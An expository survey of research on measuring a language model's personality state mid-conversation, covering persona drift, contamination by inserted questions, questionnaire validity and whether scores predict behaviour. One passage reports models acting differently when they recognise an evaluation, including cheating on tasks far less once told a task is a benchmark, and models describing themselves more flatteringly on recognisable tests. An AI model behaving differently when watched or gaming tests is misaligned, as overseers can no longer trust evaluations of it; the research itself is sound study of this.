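# Measuring a Language Model's Personality State Without Altering the Conversation

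## What a personality state is, and two ways a measurement can disturb it

A language model's personality state is how the model tends to behave at one point in a conversation, such as how warm or curt its replies are, how readily it agrees, and whether it writes about itself as a tool or as someone with tastes. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them train them to write in the character of a helpful assistant. That character can shift over a long conversation. To measure how far it shifts, researchers have given models personality questionnaires made for people, set them behavioural tests, rated transcripts, asked models about themselves, and recorded the numbers they compute internally as they process text.

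A researcher can ask a model about its personality in a fresh chat. Asking thirty turns into a conversation is riskier, because the question becomes part of the text the model is responding to.

### How the context fixes the state

A chat model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, which is called its context. The context includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot, which users normally do not see), every message from the user and every reply the model has already written. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes the input for reply i as the sequence [s, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, aᵢ], where s is the system prompt, the a's are the user's messages and the b's are the model's earlier replies. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers set during training that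 stay the same throughout a conversation, to compute a probability for each possible next token from this sequence. The software draws a token, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete.

So the weights and the context together determine the state at turn 30, which sets the probability of each possible reply. The reply is usually drawn at random, so the same context can produce a friendly answer on one draw and a cool one on the next. Any single reply is therefore a sample from the state. Only the context carries a change of manner from one turn to the next. If an assistant has grown gloomier by turn 30, something in the preceding text caused the change, and any text added at turn 30 will influence turn 31.

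Psychologists distinguish states from traits. A woman who has worried before flights, exams and dinner parties for years has anxiety as a trait. Her usually calm brother, who is waiting for a biopsy result this afternoon, is in a state of anxiety. If both were asked this afternoon how anxious they feel, their answers may well match, so a single reading cannot show whether the anxiety comes from temperament or circumstance.

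For a model, a trait is a disposition that should hold across conversations and situations. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of real programming sessions, gives an example of a disposition that looks like a trait but depends on context. When asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat, the model replies that it has no preferences. After a long coding session, the same model with identical weights may pick Python and praise its instant feedback loop. A researcher who only opened new chats would record the reticence as part of the model's character.

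### Persona drift

Persona drift is a change in a model's character or manner over the course of a conversation. Li and colleagues made one of the early measurements of it. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French or to be full of joy. Afterwards, they returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a fixed test question, such as what the chatbot does as a tourist in London, and had the model answer again. A short program scored each answer between 0 and 1. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French.

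Across 200 such conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drifted too. The LLaMA model also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from the attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped from one turn to the next. They offered this explanation as a hypothesis, since the evidence shows only a correlation between falling attention and drift.

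Both chatbots are long out of date, and the experiment measured how well they followed instructions, only some of which concerned character. The method is now more useful than the results. The test question temporarily replaced a message, so it never became part of the conversation.

Work from 2026 finds drift in newer models and in longer, more natural conversations. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models with either a real coding session or meaningless filler of the same length as context. With the coding session, 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a 0–3 scale of assistant-like manner, and the drop was often present at the earliest point measured. Length alone therefore does not explain the drop, and neither does the particular history, since shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect. Subject matter and the conversation partner also affect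 drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models stayed near their usual character in simulated coding and writing conversations but moved away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) staged 20-turn debates between models and found that Claude Haiku drew its opponents towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

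### Contamination and displacement

Suppose a woman has spent thirty turns with a chatbot, drafting a letter to a brother she has fallen out with. The chatbot's replies have become subdued. To measure how subdued, a researcher inserts a question into the conversation at turn 30, asking the chatbot how cheerful it is right now, from 0 to 9. It answers 3. The woman then asks for a closing line for her letter.

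If the question and the answer stay in the transcript, the model writes that closing line just after describing itself as rather cheerless. The line may be bleaker or more determinedly cheerful than it would have been, and either way the researcher has changed the letter. This is contamination, the effect that a measurement left in the context has on everything the model writes afterwards.

Now suppose the researcher copies the conversation, asks the question on the copy and then discards the copy. The original conversation about the letter continues unaffected. But the model gave its 3 right after a question about its cheerfulness, when the latest message would otherwise have been a request about the letter. The question may have shifted the model's manner before it began to answer, and the 3 would then measure the shifted state. This is displacement, and copying the conversation does not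 prevent it.

Here c is the context at turn 30, q is the mood question, r is the rating and u is the woman's next message. Without the measurement, the model samples turn 31 from P(· | c, u). If the question and rating stay in the conversation, it samples turn 31 from P(· | c, q, r, u). The difference between these two distributions is the contamination. The rating comes from P(· | c, q) whether the researcher asks the question in the original conversation or in a copy, although the researcher wanted to know the model's state given c alone.

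There is direct evidence that an answer left in the context steers later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put pairs of yes/no questions to 22 models whose weights are public. One pair asks whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. He wrote the first answer into the model's own turn, once as Yes and once as No, so that the two conversations differed in exactly one token, and measured how far the odds of the second answer moved:

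κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

ℓ is the logarithm of the odds of Yes over No, and a positive κ means that the first answer shifts the second toward the same answer. Across 3,600 pairs, the one-word first answer affected the second in every model, though the conversation contained no request for consistency. The direction of the effect varied, and in one model a new system prompt reversed the sign of the internal circuit that reads the earlier answer. A researcher can therefore hardly leave a mood question in the transcript and subtract a standard correction afterwards. However, Armstrong compared the effects of different answers, not the effects of asking a question and asking none, and the questions were about things like games and foods. The experiment establishes a mechanism for contamination but leaves open how much a mood question would affect later answers.

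Displacement needs a more careful baseline because every message moves the state, including the woman's next one. Measuring it means comparing the state after the test question with the state after the message she would have sent anyway. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) made that comparison inside eight models and found a median gap of 3.1 standard deviations, even though they kept neither the question nor the answer in the conversation.

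### Precedents in research on people

Social scientists recognized both problems long ago. Campbell and Stanley's 1963 chapter, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, already treated it as a truism that measuring something may change it. They called a measure reactive when the test itself prompts change. For example, a first weigh-in can prompt someone to diet, and a microphone on the desk can change how a group talks. People who take a personality test a second time usually score as better adjusted, and Campbell and Stanley attribute this partly to people working out what the test is meant to measure.

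Questions also have a real but modest effect on people's behaviour. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests of asking people whether they intended or expected to do something. Asking made the behaviour slightly more common, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). In one study, asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary under the same title, noted that a second review had reached a different conclusion. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, consider the resulting bias in health trials often small enough to ignore. That conclusion does not carry over to a language model, because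 the question becomes part of the model's only record of the conversation.

*The Effects of Measuring Emotion* (Kassam and Mendes, 2013) reports the closest human parallel to displacement. In the study, 112 people did a hard counting task. Some received negative feedback in an annoyed, incompetent tone meant to provoke anger, others received it in a warm tone meant to provoke shame, and a control group worked alone at a computer. Half of the participants rated their own emotions during the study, while the other half answered questions about their use of technology. In the anger group, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute) rose only about a fifth as much in participants who rated their emotions as in those who did not. Rating emotions made no difference in the shame group. The groups were small, with fewer than twenty people each. Kassam and Mendes could detect the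 effect only because they also measured cardiac output, which does not depend on asking people how they feel.

Two remedies from this literature matter for models. One is the four-group design that Richard Solomon published in 1949. Two groups of pupils take a test before a lesson and two do not. One group in each pair gets the lesson, and all four take the final test. Comparing the two groups that had no lesson isolates the effect of the early test. Comparing the benefit of the lesson with and without an early test shows whether testing changed how pupils responded to teaching. Solomon found that the early test made spelling training less effective. With people, the design needs large random groups because the same pupil can't go through all four conditions, but a researcher studying a model can start every condition from an exact copy of the same conversation.

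The other remedy is to measure without asking questions. In their 1966 book *Unobtrusive Measures*, Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell and two colleagues collected ways to do this. *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research* (Araujo and Neijens, 2021) cites the book's definition: such measures need no cooperation from a respondent and "do not themselves contaminate the response". For example, wear on a floor shows where visitors walked, and wear on a book's pages shows what readers turned to. But it can be unclear what a trace means. Researchers have variously treated the use of words such as "my" and "me" as a sign of Machiavellianism, narcissism and self-confidence. Rating a model's transcript likewise leaves the conversation unaltered, but it can be unclear what the rated text indicates about the model's personality state.

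### Judging a measurement

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. With a model, one can test this directly by asking the same question twenty times in the same context and looking at the spread of answers. A measurement is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure, which reliability does not guarantee. For example, if a model answers 5 to every mood question in every conversation, its mood score is perfectly reliable but does not measure mood.

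Two kinds of evidence for validity matter most here. Convergent validity is agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing, and it counts for more when the methods have different weaknesses. This agreement can break down in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models still gave answers true to their assigned character when asked directly, while their spontaneous behaviour in the same conversations drifted away from it. Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts later behaviour, such as how the model will reply to the next message.

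A measurement can also use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes each token. To find a pattern of activations that corresponds to cheerfulness, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be happy and one telling it to be sad. They averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the sad average from the happy one, adjusting for how much each number varies anyway. The result is a direction v in the space of activations. The score for the activations h at any later token is the dot product s = h · v, called the projection, and a higher score means a closer match with the happy pole. A direction used in this way is called a linear probe.

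The probe might pick up only cheerful vocabulary, so researchers need to check it. One check is steering, in which the researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model writes and sees whether the text becomes happier. The probe's main advantage is that it can work without a question. A researcher can read the activations before asking anything and again afterwards, which makes it possible to measure displacement. However, if a model's weights are secret, only its developer can take these readings.

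A good estimate of a personality state late in a dialogue has to leave the dialogue unchanged, reflect the state as it was before the measurement, and predict what the model does next. Researchers can check the first requirement by looking at the transcript. The second is harder to check, because a disposition shows only in response to a stimulus, and every test question is itself a stimulus. To check a prediction about turn 31, they can sample that turn many times and compare the replies with the prediction. A rating of turns 25 to 30 may accurately describe how subdued the chatbot has been, yet fail to predict a cheerful reply at turn 31 after the user jokes about her brother.

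## Personality questionnaires in a fresh session and their sensitivity to wording

Researchers often score a language model's personality with an inventory, a standard questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. The respondent rates short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". The rating scale is fixed, commonly from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Most of these studies use inventories that cover the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and to take stress badly) and openness to experience.

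Researchers usually give the questionnaire in a fresh session, a new chat that contains only the instructions and the items, so there is no conversation to contaminate. The questionnaire could still displace the state it is meant to measure, because the researcher sees only how the model answers when given a personality test.

### From an item to a score

Giving a questionnaire item to a model takes more decisions than giving it to a person. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from an instruction, the item and the list of permitted answers. In one prompt, the model rates from 1 to 5 how accurately "I value cooperation over competition" describes it, and in another the answers run from A to E.

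The researcher then has to turn the model's output into a number. One way is to let the model write a reply and pick out the digit. The other is to read the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer as the next token and ignore all other tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.02 to "4", 0.01 to "3" and 0.01 to "2", and the remaining 0.96 goes to openings such as "As an AI". Rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities of the three digits are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The most likely permitted answer is 4, and the weighted average is 3.25. If the researcher had let the same model write a reply, it would almost certainly have declined to rate itself.

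Likelihood scoring produces a score even for a model that would refuse the question, but it works only where the developer gives access to token probabilities. Written answers need a rule for refusals, and the rule can affect the result. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) entered every unusable answer as a 3, the midpoint of the scale. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) discarded a whole run if any answer was unusable.

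Researchers can also present the items in one long chat or in separate ones. Serapio-García and colleagues scored each item separately so that no item could influence another. This precaution makes sense because Armstrong found that a single earlier yes or no shifts a model's next answer.

### A middling score that means nothing

Most inventories include reverse-worded items. An extraversion scale might contain "I am outgoing" and also "I am quiet", and whoever scores it flips the answers to the quiet items by subtracting them from 6, so that a high number always means more extraversion. The trait score is the average. Reverse-worded items guard against respondents who agree with whatever they read, but the average hides what they catch. Take a scale with two outgoing items and two quiet ones:

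| Respondent | Outgoing items | Quiet items, as answered | Quiet items, flipped | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| In between | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Agrees with everything | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 3.0 |

The last two respondents both score 3.0. One is moderately outgoing, while the other has claimed to be both outgoing and quiet and scores 3.0 only because the questionnaire has equal numbers of outgoing and quiet items. If the researcher replaces one quiet item with an outgoing one, the same habit of agreeing gives (4 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 3.5, and the model appears to have become more sociable.

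Sühr and colleagues measured this habit as the average score on the ordinary items minus the average on the flipped ones. The first two respondents in the table score 0, and the third scores 2. More than a million people who filled in a 50-item inventory online averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The habit may come from training, since companies tune chatbots on the preferences of human raters, who may favour replies that agree with them.

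These three models are history now. The check itself costs nothing extra, because any inventory with reverse-worded items already contains the data for it.

### The case for taking the scores seriously

Serapio-García and colleagues gave personality inventories to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families and applied the standards psychologists use for new tests for people. Their main instrument was the 300-item IPIP-NEO. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

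One of those standards is internal consistency, commonly measured by Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. Calculating it therefore requires many respondents who differ, and a single model is a poor substitute for them. Sühr and colleagues gave the same items to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three randomness settings and found no variation in most of the answers.

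Serapio-García and colleagues simulated many respondents by having each model play different people. Each prompt opened with one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Combining these with different phrasings of the instructions and answer options gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The researchers then checked the responses for internal consistency and three kinds of validity. First, scores for the same trait on two questionnaires had to correlate; for example, IPIP-NEO extraversion had to correlate with extraversion on a second, 44-item inventory. Second, this correlation had to exceed those with the scales for other traits by at least 0.40 on average. Third, each trait had to relate to outside criteria as it does in people, which the researchers checked using eleven further tests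 of characteristics that earlier research had linked to the Big Five.

Some models passed under some ways of prompting. Reliability and validity were better in larger models and in models with additional training to follow instructions. That trend favours inventories, since today's models are much larger and better trained than most of the 18. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes the literature as supporting the validity and reliability of these assessments, but lists several groups who disagree.

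The results support a narrower claim than "models have measurable personalities", because the differences between respondents came largely from the biographies. A high alpha means that a character the model plays as talkative on one item is also sociable on the next. This consistency is useful for simulating survey respondents. But in an ordinary chat the assistant has no biography, and the spread among 1,250 invented people is little evidence of where that assistant stands on any trait. The eleven outside criteria were also questionnaires, so some of their agreement with the IPIP-NEO could come from a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way.

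### Whether the five traits appear at all

Sühr and colleagues doubted that alpha means anything for a model. Psychologists treat an answer as a trait plus noise, in the simplest case

X = λW + ε

where W is the respondent's standing on the traits, X the answers, ε everything else that influences them, and λ the loadings, which state how strongly each item reflects each trait. In human data the loadings form a tidy pattern. Extraversion items rise and fall together and have little to do with conscientiousness items, and the reverse-worded items load with the opposite sign. An inventory is measurement invariant if this relation between trait and answer is the same in every group that takes it. Formally, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w): among respondents with the same trait level w, the distribution F of answers x does not depend on the group v. Without invariance, a 4 from a model and a 4 from a person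 need not mean the same thing.

The study tested this with the 60-item BFI-2, giving Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a hundred personas each. In some runs each item had its own chat, and in others the whole questionnaire ran in one. A third version used no personas, and the researchers dictated the answer to the first item before the model answered the other 59. No model reproduced the human pattern under any of these conditions. Only GPT-4 showed signs of treating ordinary and reverse-worded items as opposites, and those signs were weaker when runs differed only in the dictated first answer.

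When the questionnaire was given in one chat, alpha looked excellent, at 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people. But alpha measures reliability only if the assumed structure fits the data. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable, the simplest model with one factor per trait fell short by about the same amount for GPT-4 (0.78) and people (0.79). When Sühr and colleagues split each trait into its three known parts (extraversion, for example, into sociability, assertiveness and energy), the fit rose to 0.90 for people but dropped to 0.55 for GPT-4.

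This is good evidence against reading alpha on its own, but weaker evidence about models in general, because it covers only three models and one inventory. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that a longer inventory or a better model might fit. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a general rule that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, "if it exists at all". Researchers should therefore check invariance before reporting that a model is more agreeable than the average person.

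### Asking the same thing in other words

Alpha measures consistency across different items. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, asked the more basic question of whether a model gives the same answer to the same item when the item is presented differently. They collected 693 statements from 39 psychological instruments and had 17 models agree or disagree with each.

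Some of the changes were cosmetic, such as ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, adding a space, or replacing "Answer" with "Response". With one extra space after the colon, the small model Falcon-7B went from answering every question properly to answering none. When the prompt ended in a question mark, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 kept only 33% of its answers, fewer than the 50% expected from random answers. GPT-4 kept between 88% and 95% across the eight cosmetic changes. Other changes altered the content. Shu and colleagues swapped "Yes or No" for "True or False", reversed the order of the two options, or turned the statement into its opposite, which should flip the answer. Most models failed to flip consistently, as would a model that agrees with every statement in an inventory.

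The collapses caused by a stray space occurred in small, early models and had mostly disappeared in GPT-4 by 2023. Tosato and colleagues provide more recent evidence with a test suite called PERSIST. They tested 25 models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders. Except in the tests of reasoning, the researchers turned off randomness in the output so that any difference came from the changes they had made.

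Reordering the items alone changed the answers. Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters showed a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. That is a modest variation for one item, and averaging over the eight or ten items of a trait would reduce it further if the items varied independently. But it is large enough to outweigh the small differences between models that a single run of an inventory might suggest.

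With randomness off, the order of the items can affect the answers only if earlier items and answers stay in the chat. The order effect that Tosato and colleagues measured by shuffling the items is therefore the influence of earlier items and answers on later ones. When the model answers item 40, the chat already contains 39 of its ratings of itself.

The study also compared answers with and without the earlier questionnaire items in the context. Keeping those items made answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters but less variable in the four larger ones. A model can become consistent by matching what it has already written about itself, and that consistency would not show how it behaves elsewhere. In the four larger models, rewording the items made answers vary more than reordering them did, which suggests that these models were sensitive to phrasing even where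 order had little effect.

Tosato and colleagues found that ratings varied more when models wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, as many current models do. They saw this in GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Different runs produced different justifications, which led to different ratings. Where token probabilities were available, the models mostly became more confident in each answer even as their answers spread further apart. A high probability on "4" is therefore poor evidence that the model will choose 4 again.

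To test whether the answers varied because the items made no sense for a chatbot, the researchers rewrote them. For example, they changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, and they warn that a chatbot used in therapy could change its approach within a session. Both claims go beyond the data. Variation in ratings does not show a fault in the architecture, and the "conversation history" in these experiments consisted of earlier items from the same questionnaire, with no user and no task. The experiments do show that running an inventory once, in one order and one wording, gives only one of a range of possible scores.

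### Answering to look good

People taking personality tests tend to endorse admirable statements about themselves and reject shameful ones. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called social desirability bias, since the 1950s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes how some tests include statements designed to detect it, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who marks that as true is probably describing themselves too favourably. The same answer might be accurate for a chatbot trained to apologise at the first complaint, so statements designed to detect the bias in people are hard to interpret when a chatbot answers them.

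In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many items from a 100-item Big Five inventory they showed at once, opening a new session for each batch. Twenty items in a row are plainly a personality test, which would not be clear from a single item about enjoying parties.

As the batches grew from one item to twenty, GPT-4 described itself more flatteringly on all five traits. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, about the distance between an average person and someone in the top eighth of the population. Every model tested shifted in the same direction. When the batches grew from one item to ten, the shifts ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and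 newer and larger models tended to shift more.

Two further results make it unlikely that the extra text in larger batches explains the whole shift. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which shifted less, did so about half the time. And when Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, one item shifted its answers about as far as five items had. Neither paraphrasing nor shuffling the items removed the effect. Shuffling therefore hardly changes the average, although Tosato and colleagues found that it changes individual answers. Rewriting every item to state the opposite cut GPT-4's shift by about half, so a tendency to agree with every item explains at most part of it.

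The scores were highly consistent throughout, with an alpha above 0.93 for all items together, but consistency does not make scores accurate when every answer is biased in the same direction.

Of GPT-4's two neuroticism scores, 2.87 comes closer than 2.02 to how the model answers when there is little sign of a test, but it is still a self-report. The experiment also cannot show whether the model becomes calmer when assessed or only rates itself as calmer. Separating the two would require a measurement that does not depend on the model's own ratings.

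Models have since become better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes audits by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The audits found internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models doing long tasks for OpenAI's safety evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed them a lot. Naming the wrong purpose shifted results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. The newest models may react to less information. In a quick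 and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version barely reacted.

Although none of these 2026 results involves a personality inventory, they are relevant to inventories because a model can easily recognise the purpose of an item such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", rated from 1 to 5.

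### Whether the human concept applies

All of this assumes that the inventory measures something in the model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, compared models' responses to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and judged that none was fully met. They argue that the tests do not measure an equivalent of human personality, and that researchers would do better to evaluate what models do and develop new concepts for whatever is stable in them. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion because models' scores depend so much on context and phrasing that scales built for a stable structure describe them badly.

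One reply is to make a narrower claim. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "personality" only for patterns in questionnaire answers and denies that these show traits in the human sense. This position is hard to fault, but it makes the scores interesting only if the pattern also appears outside questionnaires.

A more ambitious reply is that a score only needs to predict something. Insurers use postcodes to predict claims without assuming that a postcode is part of anyone's character. If a model's agreeableness score predicted how often it would give in to a user who is wrong, the score would be useful whatever it measured. This reply seems right, and it answers the general objection. It also sets a harder standard, because agreement with other questionnaires no longer counts for much. Researchers who have compared models' self-ratings with their behaviour have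 often found that the two don't match.

Comparing a model with people still requires invariance. Without it, a researcher can predict a model's behaviour by checking that model's own record for the behaviour that accompanies a score of 4, but can't say that the model is more neurotic than most people.

### What a fresh session leaves out at turn 30

Suppose a researcher gives each item its own chat, averages over many wordings, checks for agreement bias, and finds that the score predicts how the model behaves in new chats. She has learned a good deal about P(· | q), the model's answers to a question q with nothing before it. But the state at turn 30 depends on c, the thirty turns of conversation, and her data don't include c. Repeating the inventory in a thousand new chats would make her estimate more precise but no closer to the state at turn 30. The coding assistant that named a favourite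 programming language only after a long session would have passed all her checks.

She could give the inventory again late in the conversation and subtract the earlier scores. Studies that tried something similar give reason for caution. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models kept rating themselves the same while outside raters saw strongly drawn characters fade. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), the ranking of simulated characters by their values became less stable as conversations grew longer.

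Subtraction also needs measurement invariance, this time between two points in one conversation. The model has to use the scale the same way at turn 30 as it did at turn 1. On the lopsided extraversion scale, with three outgoing items and one quiet one, a model that answers 3 to everything in a new chat scores 3.0. If it picks up a habit of agreeing after thirty turns of going along with a user, and now answers 4 to everything, its score rises to 3.5. The researcher would record a rise in extraversion, though the model is no more outgoing than before.

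## Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

Several teams have tested whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does. They give a model a questionnaire, set it a task, and calculate the correlation (r) between score and behaviour. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and at 0 the score does not help predict the behaviour.

Some of these studies test whether models with higher scores behave differently from those with lower scores. Others compare a model with itself under different conditions. Comparisons within one model matter most for measuring a personality state, because the weights are the same at turn 1 and turn 30. A questionnaire could rank ten chatbots correctly by warmth and still miss every change in warmth within a conversation.

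### Personas that change the answers more than the behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

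- In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.
- In an implicit association test, it paired names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". Lopsided pairings indicate a stereotype.
- In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. The confidence should match the model's accuracy and stay the same on review.
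- In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to other people's opinions, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing view.

Han and colleagues ran every model under 27 combinations of settings (three system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repeats). They checked whether a higher score on a trait went with the behaviour that accompanies that trait in people. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model matched the direction seen in people clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

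This result is weaker than it looks, because little about a model changed between runs. If a model is equally agreeable in all 27 runs, the small differences between its scores are noise and cannot predict its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that this was the case. When the group repeated the same settings in a new session, a model's Big Five scores correlated with its earlier ones at only 0.01 to 0.10.

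The experiment with personas avoids this problem because it changed the scores a great deal. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, repeated the questionnaires and the sycophancy test, and used the results to predict which runs had the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by about 52 (e^β, with β = 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (β = 0.03). Across three ways of writing the persona, the coefficient for sycophancy never exceeded 0.32. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no reliable effect on the card game. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reports the same pattern in other tests, where assigned personas brought models' self-reports close to the target but left their decisions further from it.

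The choice of task may explain part of the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour. An agreeable character can keep its view on a moral dilemma and disagree kindly, but Han and colleagues scored only whether the answer changed. They might have found a larger effect on behaviour if they had also rated the tone. The finding still matters for long conversations, because thirty turns of dialogue change the context, as a persona prompt does, and in this study the persona prompt changed the questionnaire answers and the behaviour by very different amounts.

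### Scores that rank models the wrong way round

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models with one another, using tasks closer to what people ask chatbots to do. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, along with a matching task for each. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers measured how much the use of stereotyped words differed between letters for men and letters for women. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to the same city, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighbourhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager.

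Scores on the tests correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (r = 0.47). But the scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that rated themselves less prejudiced tended to behave with more bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in letters for women. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but give more biased housing advice.

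Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" makes chatbots respond with the caution that companies trained into them, while a request for a reference letter does not. That fits Salecha and colleagues' finding that models describe themselves more flatteringly when a personality test is easier to recognise. It would also explain why the larger models, which usually have more thorough training, show the widest gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour.

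The size of the negative correlations is uncertain because each test had only one task and few models were included. The correlations still show how a questionnaire can mislead. A company that chose the chatbot with the lowest sexism score could end up with one of the chatbots that write more biased letters.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too. A sociable man may still skip a particular party. Kocielnik and colleagues note that correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20 in people, so the failures above might be due to the Big Five. Intentions predict behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47 in people. In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel, and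 how much control they think they have.

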